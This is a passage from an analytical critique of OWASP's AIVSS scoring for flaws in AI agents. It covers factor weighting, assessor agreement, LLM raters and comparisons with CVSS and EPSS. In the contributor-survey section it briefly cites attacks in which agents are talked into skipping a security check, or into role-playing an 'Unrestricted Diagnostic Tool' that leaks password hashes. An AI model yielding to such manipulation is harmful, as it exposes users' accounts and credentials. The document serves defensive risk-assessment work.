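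This result depends on several conditions, which AIVSS only partly meets. One is that each characteristic must change risk in the same direction, whatever the values of the others. Autonomy and tools probably meet this condition, since more of either rarely makes an attack less harmful. Non-determinism is less certain, because an agent whose behaviour varies is harder to control, but a hostile message may also work on it only one time in ten.

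Equal weighting also requires the characteristics to have comparable spreads, which is why Dawes standardized his variables before adding them. AIVSS doesn't standardize its ratings. OWASP rates opacity 1 in all ten of its v0.8 examples, so opacity doesn't affect their ranking, even though it has the same weight as the other characteristics. Autonomy is rated 1 in nine of the ten. Identity affects the ranking far more because its ratings range from 0 to 1.

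The last condition is the hardest to meet because AIVSS has no agreed outcome to compare its scores with. Dawes could check his sums against grades, diagnoses or later ratings to see when they worked. His result is also about sums, so it could at most support adding up the factors, not multiplying that sum by the distance between the base score and 10.

OWASP appears to consider some factors more important than others, because it lists the ones with the highest impact for each core risk. Doubling the weight of the three listed for memory manipulation (persistence, context and opacity) would raise the factors' share of the gap in the poisoned memory example from 75% to 81%. This would move the score from 8.9 to 9.1, which is in the Critical band, though nobody has shown that doubling these weights would be better.

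### Counting one fact several times

Even with equal weights, a fact counts more than once if it raises several ratings. Suppose a company has a support chatbot that answers questions but can't take any action. It gets 0 for autonomy, 0 for tools and 0.5 for language, and its other seven factors add up to 2.5. The company then lets the chatbot control the company's cloud servers without approval. This one change raises all three ratings to 1, because the chatbot now acts alone in a live system, has a powerful tool and takes natural-language instructions that determine what the tool does.

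The table shows the effect on a flaw with a base score of 8.0, using the default threat multiplier and no credit for defences.

| Treatment of the new access | Factor sum | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 3.0 | 8.6 | High |
| Counted under tools only | 4.0 | 8.8 | High |
| Counted under autonomy, tools and language | 5.5 | 9.1 | Critical |

One defense of AIVSS is that the change made the chatbot worse in three ways. This is fair for autonomy, because the company could have added the tool and kept an approval step, which would have made the factor sum 4.5 and the score 8.9. The defense is weaker for language, because the language rating automatically goes to 1 once a chatbot that runs on natural language gets a tool to control. Any such tool therefore adds at least half a point to the factor sum beyond its own rating.

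Correlated ratings can reveal overlap between factors. In OWASP's ten v0.8 examples, language and context have the same rating in nine, and their correlation is 0.93. Two factors that always rise and fall together work like one factor with double weight. Ten invented scenarios are too few to establish that these two overlap, but if the pattern held across a few hundred real agents, OWASP would have good reason to merge them. The overlap between the factors and the CVSS base score needs a separate check.

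### Adding, multiplying and taking the worst

Whether overlap matters also depends on how a formula combines its ratings. Adding them assumes each characteristic contributes the same amount whatever the other ratings are, so a low rating on one can make up for a high rating on another. Multiplying them assumes each characteristic scales the rest, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Taking the maximum assumes only the worst characteristic matters.

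Two agents can rank in opposite orders under these assumptions. In the next table, one agent acts alone in live systems but has only read-only tools. The other has limited autonomy and limited tools.

| Agent | Autonomy | Tools | Sum | Product | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, read-only | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Limited in both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Adding gives the agents equal risk scores, multiplying gives the second a higher score, and taking the maximum gives the first a higher score. For damage such as deleting files, multiplying makes the most sense, because an agent that can't change anything can't delete anything, however freely it acts. For leaks, multiplying could be badly wrong, since an agent that can only read may still reveal what it has read.

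No single rule for combining factors suits every kind of harm, so designers often mix rules. In AIVSS v0.8, the assessor adds the factors, then multiplies the sum by the gap between the base score and the maximum score. TrustX takes the highest dimension score, which makes sense for properties that are dangerous on their own. Taking the highest score requires a 3 to be about equally serious on all twelve dimensions, including memory and data sensitivity.

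### Can anyone add ordinal ratings?

Adding the ratings also assumes that the steps between them are equal, although the ratings are ordinal. No evidence shows that going from 0 to 0.5 on tools is as bad as going from 0.5 to 1. An agent with tightly restricted tools might be a fifth as dangerous as one with broad access, or four-fifths as dangerous.

OWASP tells users not to average finished scores because the scores are ordinal, but its own formula averages ten ordinal ratings.

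Statisticians have argued for decades about how much this matters. S. S. Stevens, in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), held that averaging is strictly legitimate only when the distances between values are meaningful. Frederic Lord replied in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953) with a story about a professor who sells numbered football shirts. The numbers are only labels, but when the first-year students complain that theirs are too low, a statistician averages them and learns something useful about whether the draw was fair. Lord thought the arithmetic was acceptable if it answered the question being asked.

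A practical way to test the middle value in a risk score is to change it and see whether the conclusions hold. Lowering every "partial" rating in OWASP's ten v0.8 examples from 0.5 to 0.2 leaves the examples in the same order, but it moves the attack on the water supply from Critical to High and goal manipulation from High to Medium.

The change also puts the ten flaws back in the order of their CVSS base scores. Cascading failures overtake impersonation only if a partial rating is worth more than about 0.43. This is the only change of order that the agent's characteristics produce in OWASP's examples, and it depends on an untested assumption about how much a partial rating is worth.

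Designers can avoid the arithmetic by using a decision table, which assigns an outcome to each combination of ratings. The ratings need an order but not numerical values. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, has rebuilt CVSS v4.0 as a decision table that gives a severity band instead of a numerical score. OWASP is working on a decision-tree method to accompany AIVSS.

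The difficulty is that ten factors with three values each allow 59,049 combinations, even before the assessor considers the flaw. FIRST addressed this by beginning with groups of combinations, but choosing the groups also requires judgement.

### Cox on risk matrices

The best-known criticism of coarse ratings concerns the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side, impact on the other and a grade in each cell. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, sometimes less than 10%. Very different risks can fall in the same cell, and a smaller risk can get a higher grade than a larger one.

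The second problem is easiest to see in a two-by-two matrix that splits likelihood and loss at 50% each. A risk is High if both are above 50%, Low if both are below, and Medium otherwise.

| Risk | Likelihood | Share of value lost | Expected loss | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 35% | 14% | Low |
| B | 10% | 65% | 6.5% | Medium |

Risk A has more than twice the expected loss of risk B but gets the lower grade. For both risks, likelihood and loss add up to 75%. If all of a company's risks followed that pattern, every Low risk would have a greater expected loss than every Medium one, and the company would do better by choosing at random. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in cases like this, where likelihood falls as impact rises.

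AI agents could easily fit this pattern, because they may often make small mistakes, such as giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and very rarely do something disastrous, such as deleting a database. The GovTech framework's two minimum ratings work like a matrix with two grades, so Cox's argument applies directly to them. CORTEX avoids the boundaries between cells by putting likelihood and impact through a continuous curve, but its inputs are still rough ratings from 0 to 5.

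The argument applies less directly to AIVSS, which doesn't use a grid. But its severity bands can have the first problem, since flaws of very different severity can share a band.

### Is a rough rule better than none?

A company that rejects AIVSS still has to decide what to fix first, probably by relying on an expert's unaided judgement. An expert can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one, and can judge the same flaw differently a week later. In Dawes's examples, crude sums outperformed people who had the same information, so a formula with arbitrary weights could still improve on expert judgement.

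A written formula is also easier to correct. If two assessors give the poisoned memory example scores of 8.9 and 8.2, they can compare their ratings, find that they disagree about language and self-modification, and check what the agent does. Two experts who call a flaw "serious" and "moderate" without a formula first have to work out why they disagree.

These advantages depend on how people use the formula. Dawes's sums did better than the experts partly because nobody changed the results to match what the experts already thought. OWASP adjusted its v0.5 ratings to fit a ranking, so the formula could no longer correct that ranking. The second advantage disappears if a company reports only the final number, as OWASP's guidance for v0.8 allows.

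Unaided judgement is also a weak baseline for evaluating AIVSS. A team could use a simpler rule, such as ranking flaws by CVSS base score and moving up any that affect an agent able to act without approval. That rule is just as transparent as AIVSS and needs one extra judgement per flaw instead of ten. The other nine are justified only if AIVSS gives better priorities than the simpler rule.

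## Do different assessors reach the same score?

In the one published test of AIVSS, pairs of assessors put a threat in the same severity band 92% of the time. The test, reported in *Beyond the Mandate*, the security analysis of Google's payments protocol, used v0.5, and nobody appears to have published one for v0.8. OWASP's instructions also allow two readings of what the assessor should rate, and the choice between them can move a minor flaw in the email assistant from Low to Medium.

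### The AIVSS test

One person had already scored the threats for the main analysis in *Beyond the Mandate*. Eight others, from universities and industry, then used the same rubric to rate 25 threats, after two uncounted practice examples. The researchers calculated the scores and bands from these ratings, which ruled out arithmetic mistakes by the assessors and made it harder for them to adjust a rating to reach the band they had in mind.

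The derived bands matched in 92.3% of pairwise comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 84.6% to 98.0%. The participants reproduced the first assessor's band in 111 of 120 ratings.

Agreement on the band is a lenient test because the bands are wide. Under v0.5, a flaw with a base score of 7.0 is rated Medium for any factor sum from 1.5 to 7.0. Two assessors could therefore give opposite ratings on five of the ten factors and still agree on the band.

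Some agreement also happens by chance, especially when most flaws belong in one band. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two assessors, corrects for this:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The next table shows two invented cases in which a pair of assessors agree on 92% of flaws.

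| How each assessor uses the bands | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Medium, half High | 92% | 50% | 0.84 |
| 90% Medium, 10% High | 92% | 82% | 0.56 |

The second case may be closer to the payments study, where only eight of the 48 threats were High in any deployment. The researchers anticipated this problem and used Gwet's AC2 as their main statistic, which corrects for chance and works better than kappa when one category dominates. They checked it against Krippendorff's alpha. Both statistics were weighted so that a one-band disagreement counts far less than a disagreement of two or three bands. This weighting suits an ordinal scale, but it is lenient for AIVSS because OWASP tells teams to act on any difference that crosses a band boundary.

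The larger limitation is that all the assessors worked from the same threats and rubric. The study shows that people can apply that rubric consistently to one well-documented protocol. A company scoring its own agent also has to find out how the agent works and interpret OWASP's instructions, and either step could lead to disagreements that the study could not detect.

### Two readings of the rubric

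The v0.8 criteria describe the agent, but in many worked examples OWASP rates how much each characteristic matters to one attack. OWASP seems to favour the second approach, since it calls the AARS a "Vulnerability-Specific Score".

The conflict was greater in v0.5. Under that version's checklist, assessors were to calculate a "single, static AARS" for the agent, independent of any flaw, and reuse it for all ten core risks. Yet the worked examples in the same document have ten different factor sums, from 1.0 to 8.5. The examples involve different agents, which explains some of the variation, but not the 1.0 that OWASP based on the supply chain attack rather than the agent.

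Suppose two careful assessors use v0.8 to score a flaw in the email assistant's code for opening attachments, which a malformed file can exploit. Both know the same facts and choose the lower value wherever the criteria are unclear. However, one rates the assistant as a whole, while the other rates only what matters to this attack.

| Factor | Rating the agent | Rating relevance | Second reader's reason |
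|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 1 | The assistant opens attachments without asking |
| Tools | 0.5 | 0.5 | The attacker's code could use the mailbox |
| Language | 1 | 0 | The attack is in code |
| Context | 0.5 | 0 | The file works whatever else is in the inbox |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | 0 | The faulty code behaves the same way each time |
| Opacity | 0.5 | 0.5 | The logs don't explain why a message went out |
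| Persistence | 1 | 0 | The attack doesn't need the assistant's notes |
| Identity | 0 | 0 | One account |
| Multi-agent | 0 | 0 | No other agents |
| Self-modification | 0 | 0 | The attack doesn't use it |
| Factor sum | 5.0 | 2.0 | |

The effect on the score depends on the flaw. The next table shows the effect for a minor flaw, then for one that gives an attacker full control of the machine. Both cases use the default threat multiplier and give no credit for defences.

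| Base score | Rating the agent | Rating relevance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 5.9 (Medium) | 3.6 (Low) | 2.3 |
| 9.3 | 9.6 (Critical) | 9.4 (Critical) | 0.2 |

The disagreement hardly matters for the serious flaw, but it changes the severity band of the minor one. If the first reader had also chosen the higher values for the three doubtful factors (context, non-determinism and self-modification), the factor sum would have been 6.5 and the score 7.1. One reader would then have rated the same flaw in the same assistant High, and the other would have rated it Low.

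A team whose members use different readings can also rank flaws in the wrong order. Suppose the first reader scores a flaw with a base score of 3.0, and the second scores another code-level flaw in the same assistant with a base score of 5.0. The results are 6.4 and 6.0, so the milder flaw ranks higher. If either reader had scored both flaws, the more serious one would have scored more than a point higher.

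Rating relevance fits v0.8 better than rating the agent, because both the instructions and the examples support that reading. It takes more judgement, though, because the assessor has to imagine how the attack would unfold and decide whether a factor such as memory would make it worse. Two assessors can imagine different attacks. Rating the agent is easier to repeat, but it adds points for characteristics unrelated to the flaw. OWASP could keep most of the benefits of both by having assessors rate the agent once, then requiring a written reason to set a factor to 0 for a particular flaw.

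OWASP's own ratings changed a good deal between v0.5 and v0.8. Nine of the ten factors appear in both versions, which gives 90 pairs of ratings across the ten scenarios, and only 50 of those pairs match. Of the 40 that changed, 37 went up, and 14 changed by a full point, from one end of the scale to the other. For example, persistence went from 0 to 1 in the goal manipulation scenario, which involves a long-running assistant in both versions. The criteria and some scenario details also changed, so this comparison doesn't measure agreement between assessors, but it does suggest that the people who know the framework best can reach quite different ratings for similar cases.

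### Disagreement in the base score

Every AIVSS score starts from a CVSS base score, and CVSS assessors disagree too. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people, who had used CVSS for an average of six and a half years, to score four security problems each under v3.1.

One flaw was in Google Chrome and another in Adobe Acrobat. In both cases, a victim runs malicious code by opening harmful content that usually arrives over the internet, so an assessor could argue that the attack comes from the network or takes place on the victim's own computer. About 70% chose Network and 30% Local for Chrome, while about 40% chose Network and 60% Local for Acrobat. The majority choice matched FIRST's published examples both times, but the study classed agreement on both flaws as poor. Finn's coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and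 about 0 for random answers, was 0.33 for Chrome and 0.21 for Acrobat.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same four problems again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. Most individual ratings may well have stayed the same, because if each rating had an independent one-in-four chance of changing, about 68% of people would change at least one of their four. But even a quarter of ratings changing severity band with no new information would be a serious problem for a team that sets deadlines by band.

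For common types of flaw, Wunder and colleagues concentrated on three metrics that experienced assessors had called hard to judge: Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope. That choice probably makes the study overstate disagreement. Scope, which records whether the damage spreads to other systems, was one of the two metrics on which NIST and JetBrains disagreed in the case described earlier. The study probably also understates disagreement in another respect, because it left out the metrics that depend most on how a particular system is set up. Participants commented 67 times that they lacked the context to judge a flaw's impact, compared with three times for User Interaction. The impact of a flaw in an agent depends heavily on what the agent's owner has connected it to, so base scores for agents could be less consistent than those in the survey.

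Training assessors might not help much. Wunder and colleagues found that mistakes had more to do with the metrics themselves than with an assessor's experience or knowledge of the documentation, which about 30% of participants had never read. Clearer metrics may help more, and CVSS v4.0 replaced Scope with separate metrics for subsequent systems. Because of this change, the survey's figures don't apply directly to the v4.0 base scores that AIVSS v0.8 requires.

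Assessors can also score prompt injection differently. In the v0.5 example of goal manipulation, OWASP rates the attack as highly complex and as needing Active user interaction, which gives a base score of 2.1. But OWASP adds that assessors can adjust both values, because very basic manipulations sometimes work and the agent may find the hostile text on its own. An assessor who chose low complexity and no interaction would get a base score of 6.9, almost five points higher, before considering the agent itself.

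The v0.8 formula would narrow that gap. With the factor sum of 6.5 from OWASP's example, the final scores would be 7.1 and 8.9, both High. A test that compared only bands would count this as agreement, even though the assessors disagree completely about how hard the attack is.

### Disagreement about the evidence

Assessors can also read the criteria in the same way and still disagree about the facts. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) uses fixed rules, so the same inputs always produce the same result. But people must supply some of the inputs, including a rating from 0 to 3 for the strength of each security control. Two assessors each made 30 of these ratings. Their ratings matched exactly in 60% of cases and differed by more than one level in only one case.

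Most of the disagreements arose where a document described a control but the assessors had no separate evidence of it to inspect. AIVSS assessors face the same problem when they choose the mitigation factor. For example, a policy may say that the email assistant filters outgoing invoices, but nobody can produce the filter's settings or test results. One assessor might accept the policy as partial mitigation, while another might give no credit. In the poisoned memory example, the score would be 7.4 with partial credit and 8.9 with none. Under the framework, assessors use the lower rating for a control when the evidence is ambiguous, which makes results more consistent and avoids giving credit for defences that may not exist.

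*AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model that rates AI agents on a range of capabilities, gives some idea of how much the evidence affects scores. Panels of three judges rate each agent from a dossier. The next table compares repeat assessments that used the same dossier with pairs of assessments in which both the dossier and the panel differed.

| Measure | Same dossier, new panel (8 repeats) | New dossier, new panel (22 pairs) |
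|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings that differ | 13.2% | 25.1% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, where both panels gave a rating | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, counting "unassessed" as an answer | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Rank correlation of overall scores | 0.93 | 0.66 |

Almost twice as many ratings differed when someone gathered the evidence afresh, and the ranking of the agents became much less stable. The comparison is rough because the first group had only eight repeats, but it suggests that a study using one shared description will make a framework look more reliable than it is in practice.

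More than half of the differences in the second group (116 of 219) arose because one panel gave a rating and the other decided it didn't have enough evidence to give one. AIVSS doesn't let assessors withhold a rating. An assessor who can't find out what the email assistant's logs record still has to enter 0, 0.5 or 1 for opacity, and a reader of the score can't tell whether that value was a guess. An "unknown" value, treated as 1 in the calculation and marked in the report, would at least show where the uncertainty was.

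### Language models as assessors

A company could avoid some of these disagreements by having a language model do the rating and setting it up so that repeated runs give nearly identical answers. A model can also rate hundreds of flaws in the time a person takes to rate one.

Repeated runs of a single model are more like one assessor repeating an assessment than many assessors each doing it once. Every run starts from the same training and instructions, so the runs can agree and still be wrong. Suppose a model learns from OWASP's poisoned memory example that searching a database counts as self-modification. It might then give every agent that searches a database a 1 for self-modification, which the criteria don't support. A hundred runs would agree perfectly, and each would add an unearned point to the factor sum.

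Comparing models with people is more informative. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a different framework from AURA, did this for the related task of labelling what an AI agent did in a risky situation, including whether its action was safe. Three people and five models labelled each sample. The human label matched the models' most common answer in 76.5% of the 226 samples that had both. When all five models agreed, the match rate was 97.7%.

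Agreement between different models was a good sign in this task, perhaps mainly because they all agreed on the easy cases. The harder cases still need people, who didn't always agree either. The human labellers agreed with one another on whether an action was safe 88.9% of the time, while the models matched the human label in 66 of 84 cases (78.6%). *AURA-Eval* uses three models from different developers for its final scoring, to reduce the chance that they share a bias.

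A security team could use that approach by having several models rate each factor and sending any factors they disagree on to a person. This would help less with the two readings of the AIVSS rubric, because the models might all use the same reading and their agreement would hide the ambiguity. *AURA-Eval* also has models judge a record of what the agent did. Rating a design from a description may be harder, so the percentages don't show how well models would score AIVSS factors.

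### Designing a better test

A sound test of AIVSS v0.8 would need agents ranging from simple search assistants to ones that control live systems, with several flaws in each. The flaws should range from minor to severe, and many should have scores near the boundary between two severity bands. Thirty or forty flaws and ten assessors would probably be enough to show large problems. The assessors should come from several organisations, work alone and not see the CVSS score or anyone else's ratings.

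Dividing the assessors into groups would show where disagreements come from. One group could work from OWASP's text alone, while another also got an instruction saying which interpretation to use. If the second group agreed much more often, a clearer sentence in OWASP's text could fix much of the problem. Some assessors could also receive a finished description of each agent while others investigated it themselves, which would separate disagreement about the criteria from disagreement about the facts. Asking everyone to rescore a few of the flaws some months later would show whether each assessor scores consistently over time.

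The researchers should keep every individual rating. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) had a panel score products from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions but kept only the averages, so nobody can calculate how closely the panel agreed. Individual ratings also help reveal a halo effect, in which an assessor's overall impression influences every rating. For example, an assessor who has decided that an agent is dangerous may give it a 1 for both opacity and identity without checking either. Ratings that rise and fall together across unrelated factors are a warning sign of this effect.

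The choice of statistic can change the conclusion about agreement, so researchers should choose it before they see the data. In the study with two assessors and 30 control ratings, the same ratings produced a kappa of 0.58 with linear weights and 0.73 with quadratic weights. On a scale from 0 to 3, a one-level disagreement counts as a third of the worst possible disagreement under linear weights and a ninth under quadratic weights.

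The reliability of a panel's average score can also mislead. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* recommends either Krippendorff's alpha or a form of the intraclass correlation that measures this reliability. If single assessors had a reliability of 0.50, the average of eight would have a reliability of about 0.89. Most companies will have one assessor or one small team, so they need the lower figure. Krippendorff's alpha also has a version for ordinal scales, which suits AIVSS better.

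Finally, the researchers should report agreement separately for each factor, the base score, the final score and the band, because it can differ a lot between them. The two formulas that Dutta and Moharir compared ranked agents in a broadly similar order but gave the same label to only 46% of them. Two assessors could likewise broadly agree on which flaws are worse but disagree on which are Critical. Agreement on the band matters most for a company that must fix Critical flaws within days but can leave High ones for weeks.

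## Do higher scores go with more attacks or harm?

Higher CVSS scores go with more attacks, but only weakly. Flaws that score 9 or above are about three times as common among exploited flaws as among flaws in general, but about nine in ten flaws with those scores have no recorded attack. The evidence OWASP offers for AIVSS in v0.8 is a survey of its own contributors' opinions. Those contributors ranked the ten core risks in an order almost unrelated to that of the published scores.

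### The contributor survey

In December 2025, contributors ranked the ten core risks by severity, and OWASP reports the ranking in rough groups. The table also gives the v0.8 score of each risk's worked example.

| Place in the survey | Core risks and example scores |
|---|---|
| First | Access control violation (9.7) |
| Close behind | Critical systems interaction (9.2), goal manipulation (7.1) |
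| Upper middle | Orchestration (10.0), tool misuse (9.9), memory manipulation (8.9) |
| Middle | Supply chain (9.7), impersonation (9.3) |
| Lowest | Cascading failures (9.4), untraceability (8.3) |

If the risks in each group count as tied, the rank correlation between the survey and the scores is 0.03. Goal manipulation causes much of the mismatch, because contributors put it near the top and its example has the lowest score of the ten. Without goal manipulation, the correlation is 0.30.

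OWASP could reply that each score describes one scenario, not a whole category. The outcome in its goal manipulation example is mild, as an online assistant drifts into giving inaccurate answers. Elsewhere in the same document, an attacker persuades a customer service agent to skip a 24-hour security check and hand over an account, and another gets password hashes by telling an agent to play an "Unrestricted Diagnostic Tool". Contributors may have had attacks like these in mind, which would have much higher base scores. The reply is fair, but it also means a close match between the survey and the scores would have been weak evidence for the formula. For a proper comparison, contributors would have to rank the ten scenarios rather than the categories.

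The survey's respondents work on the project, so the survey isn't the "external validation signal" that OWASP calls it. They gave their impressions of severity, which could be wrong in the same way as the formula. Their ranking also correlates at only about 0.1 with the order of OWASP's own list of the ten risks, so at most one of the two can be a good standard for testing the formula.

The average scores of the ten risks covered at most 31% of the available range. OWASP also says this narrow spread justifies "a weighted, multi-factor scoring approach", but it doesn't support any particular weights, and the ten factors in v0.8 all have the same weight anyway. If contributors ranked the risks from 1 to 10, the narrow spread would be a sign of disagreement, because full agreement would produce averages running from 1 to 10. If they instead rated each risk separately, it could mean that they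 considered all ten about equally severe, which would favour the flat list that OWASP argues against.

### A worked example with invented outcomes

A better test would compare scores with later attacks or harm. Suppose a company scores ten flaws in its agents with AIVSS v0.8, leaves all of them unfixed for a year and records every attack. The data in the table are invented.

| Flaw | Score | Band | Attacked? | Loss |
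|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.6 | Critical | Yes | $90,000 |
| B | 9.2 | Critical | No | |
| C | 8.8 | High | No | |
| D | 8.4 | High | Yes | $40,000 |
| E | 7.9 | High | No | |
| F | 7.3 | High | No | |
| G | 7.1 | High | Yes | $20,000 |
| H | 6.6 | Medium | Yes | $5,000 |
| I | 5.8 | Medium | No | |
| J | 3.5 | Low | No | |

A rule to fix everything rated High or above would flag seven flaws. Precision is the share of flagged flaws that attackers later exploited, and recall is the share of exploited flaws that the rule flagged.

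```
precision = 3 ÷ 7 = 43%
recall    = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%
```

The rule flags seven of the ten flaws, so choosing seven at random would give an average recall of 70%. The rule's recall is 75%. Dividing recall by the share flagged shows that the rule does only 1.07 times as well as chance, so the scores are almost no help in predicting which flaws attackers will choose.

The same scores measure severity well. Among the four attacked flaws, a higher score always goes with a larger loss, and the rule covers $150,000 of the $155,000 lost. A score can therefore be useful even if it fails to predict attacks. However, ten flaws would be far too few to establish either result.

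A real company would find this test hard to run. It sees how much harm a flaw causes only if someone attacks it, so it would never find out whether flaw B deserved its 9.2. Acting on the scores also changes the outcomes. If the company fixed the seven flagged flaws at once, the only successful attack would be on flaw H, and the scores would look useless even though they had helped prevent other attacks. Researchers who study ordinary software have less trouble with this because thousands of organisations run the same product and some are slow to install the fix, whereas an agent that a company builds for itself may run in only one place.

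### Attacks on flaws with high CVSS scores

CVSS has the longest record of such tests. It is a severity scale, so failing to predict attacks isn't in itself a defect. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". The tests still matter because US federal guidance has told organisations to use base scores when deciding what to fix first.

*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) compared 49,599 flaws in the National Vulnerability Database with 1,277 that the antivirus company Symantec had seen in real attacks. Flaws that scored 9 or above made up 14% of the database but 48% of the attacked flaws. However, about one in five attacked flaws scored below 6.

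These raw counts could mislead if, for example, Symantec watches some kinds of software more closely than others. Allodi and Massacci therefore borrowed the case-control study from medicine. They repeatedly drew samples of flaws from the database whose kinds of impact were similar to those of the attacked flaws. In these samples, 5.0% of flaws scoring 6 or more had been attacked, against 1.4% of those scoring lower. The rule "6 or above" flagged 92% of the attacked flaws, but it also flagged about three-quarters of the flaws that nobody had attacked.

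A flaw's presence in attack kits sold on the black market was more informative than a high score alone. Of the flaws in these kits that scored 6 or more, 82% had been attacked, although the kits contained only about a hundred flaws. Allodi (2014) later concluded that fixing a flaw just because of its high CVSS score is "equivalent to randomly picking vulnerabilities to fix".

In the raw counts from 2013, flaws scoring 9 or above were 3.4 times as common among attacked flaws as in the whole database, which doesn't support such a harsh verdict. The matching may explain some of the difference. Impact makes up a large part of the CVSS score, so comparing flaws of similar impact removes some of the score's information. A security team choosing from a real backlog can use that information, so the raw counts are the better guide to what the team would gain from the scores.

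The study also found that exploitability, the part of the score meant to reflect how easy an attack would be, hardly varied. Almost every flaw got an exploitability score between 8 and 10, whether or not anyone had attacked it. A component that is nearly constant can't help separate flaws, and opacity has the same problem in OWASP's examples.

### EPSS, a score trained on attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST publishes, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) describes how EPSS works. The EPSS developers collect information about each flaw, such as references to it and any published attack code, along with records of real attacks from intrusion detection systems and honeypots (decoy computers that attract attackers). A machine-learning model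 finds the combinations of features that tend to go with exploitation and recalculates the probability for every flaw each day.

Nobody chooses the EPSS weights by hand. Empirical Security's *EPSS* contrasts this with the common practice of picking "some elements that feel important" and assigning each a weight, which fairly describes how the AIVSS team worked. EPSS scores are also easier to check because they are probabilities, whereas an AIVSS score such as 7.1 doesn't correspond to a predicted rate of attacks. If EPSS gives each of a thousand flaws a 10% probability of being exploited within the month, attackers should exploit about a hundred of them in that time.

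The current version of EPSS is v5, released on 15 June 2026. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, it scored 0.633 on a test of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for v4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. The test isn't independent, because the company trains the model, and it doesn't name the measure it used.

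Empirical Security has also compared EPSS with CVSS. Its *Introducing EPSS v4*, from March 2025, reports that flagging every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more selected 50.7% of all flaws and caught 74.6% of those that attackers exploited in the following 30 days. EPSS v4 caught about as many while flagging only 6% of all flaws. *Performance*, a later page advertising the company's own models, gives figures for a stricter CVSS threshold of 9 or above.

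In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) of the University of Milan reconstructed the CVSS and EPSS v4 scores that each flaw had 30 days after publication. They selected the top 5% under each system and counted how many joined the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue within the next 180 days. The catalogue is a list of flaws that attackers have used, kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

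The next table puts the results side by side. The last column divides recall by the share flagged, so random selection would give 1.

| Test | Rule | Flagged | Precision | Recall | Times better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allodi and Massacci, raw counts | CVSS 6+ | 56% | 3.6% | 79% | 1.4 |
| | CVSS 9+ | 14% | 8.7% | 48% | 3.4 |
| Empirical Security, March 2025 | CVSS 7+ | 51% | 6% | 75% | 1.5 |
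| | EPSS v4 | 6% | 47% | About 75% | 12 |
| Empirical Security, advertised figures | CVSS 9+ | 14% | 9.5% | 40% | 2.8 |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, flaws from March to December 2025 | Top 5% by CVSS | 5% | 0.3% | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| | Top 5% by EPSS v4 | 5% | 0.8% | 40% | 8.0 |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, flaws from January to March 2026 | Top 5% by CVSS | 5% | 0.5% | 36% | 7.3 |
| | Top 5% by EPSS v4 | 5% | 0.4% | 27% | 5.5 |

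The CVSS results are stable even though the first and fifth rows are more than a decade apart and use different versions of the system. A threshold of 6 or 7 does about 1.5 times better than chance, and a threshold of 9 does about three times better. EPSS does much better than CVSS in two of the three comparisons. The exception, early 2026, includes only 11 exploited flaws, of which CVSS caught four and EPSS three.

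EPSS has a precision of 47% in the company's test and less than 1% in the Milan tests, mostly because the tests count different things. The company included flaws of any age, many of which attackers were already using, and it is fairly easy to predict that attackers will keep using a flaw. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that 38% of exploitation attempts target flaws more than ten years old. In the Milan tests, Martinuz and Ceravolo looked only at recent flaws, removed those already in the KEV catalogue and counted only new entries, which were about one flaw in a thousand. A newly discovered flaw in an AI agent also has no history of attacks, so the Milan results better indicate how hard it would be to predict attacks on agents.

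Tied scores were also a problem for CVSS. In the 2025 group, the top 5% contained 1,919 flaws, but many flaws tied at the cutoff score of 9.8. The researchers filled 1,678 of the places from these tied flaws, taking the earliest published first. Other choices among them could have changed the number of exploited flaws CVSS caught from five of the 40 to between three and nine, still well below the 16 that EPSS caught. AIVSS would have even more ties under OWASP's rule that scores within a band are equal.

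One flaw in the Milan study shows how much a ranking can depend on who supplied the score and when. A week after the flaw was published, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside provider but an EPSS probability of 3.5%. By day 30, NIST's database had its own score of 8.8, which took the flaw out of the top 5% under CVSS. By then its EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%, and CISA added the flaw to the catalogue in March 2026.

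### Four scoring systems on the same flaws

An earlier comparison, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), was unfavorable to EPSS. It applied four systems to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024: CVSS, EPSS, SSVC (a decision tree that recommends an action) and the Exploitability Index (an academic score from a neural network that reads descriptions of flaws). Microsoft has had its own index of the same name since 2008, according to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), and Hellsten and colleagues confuse the two.

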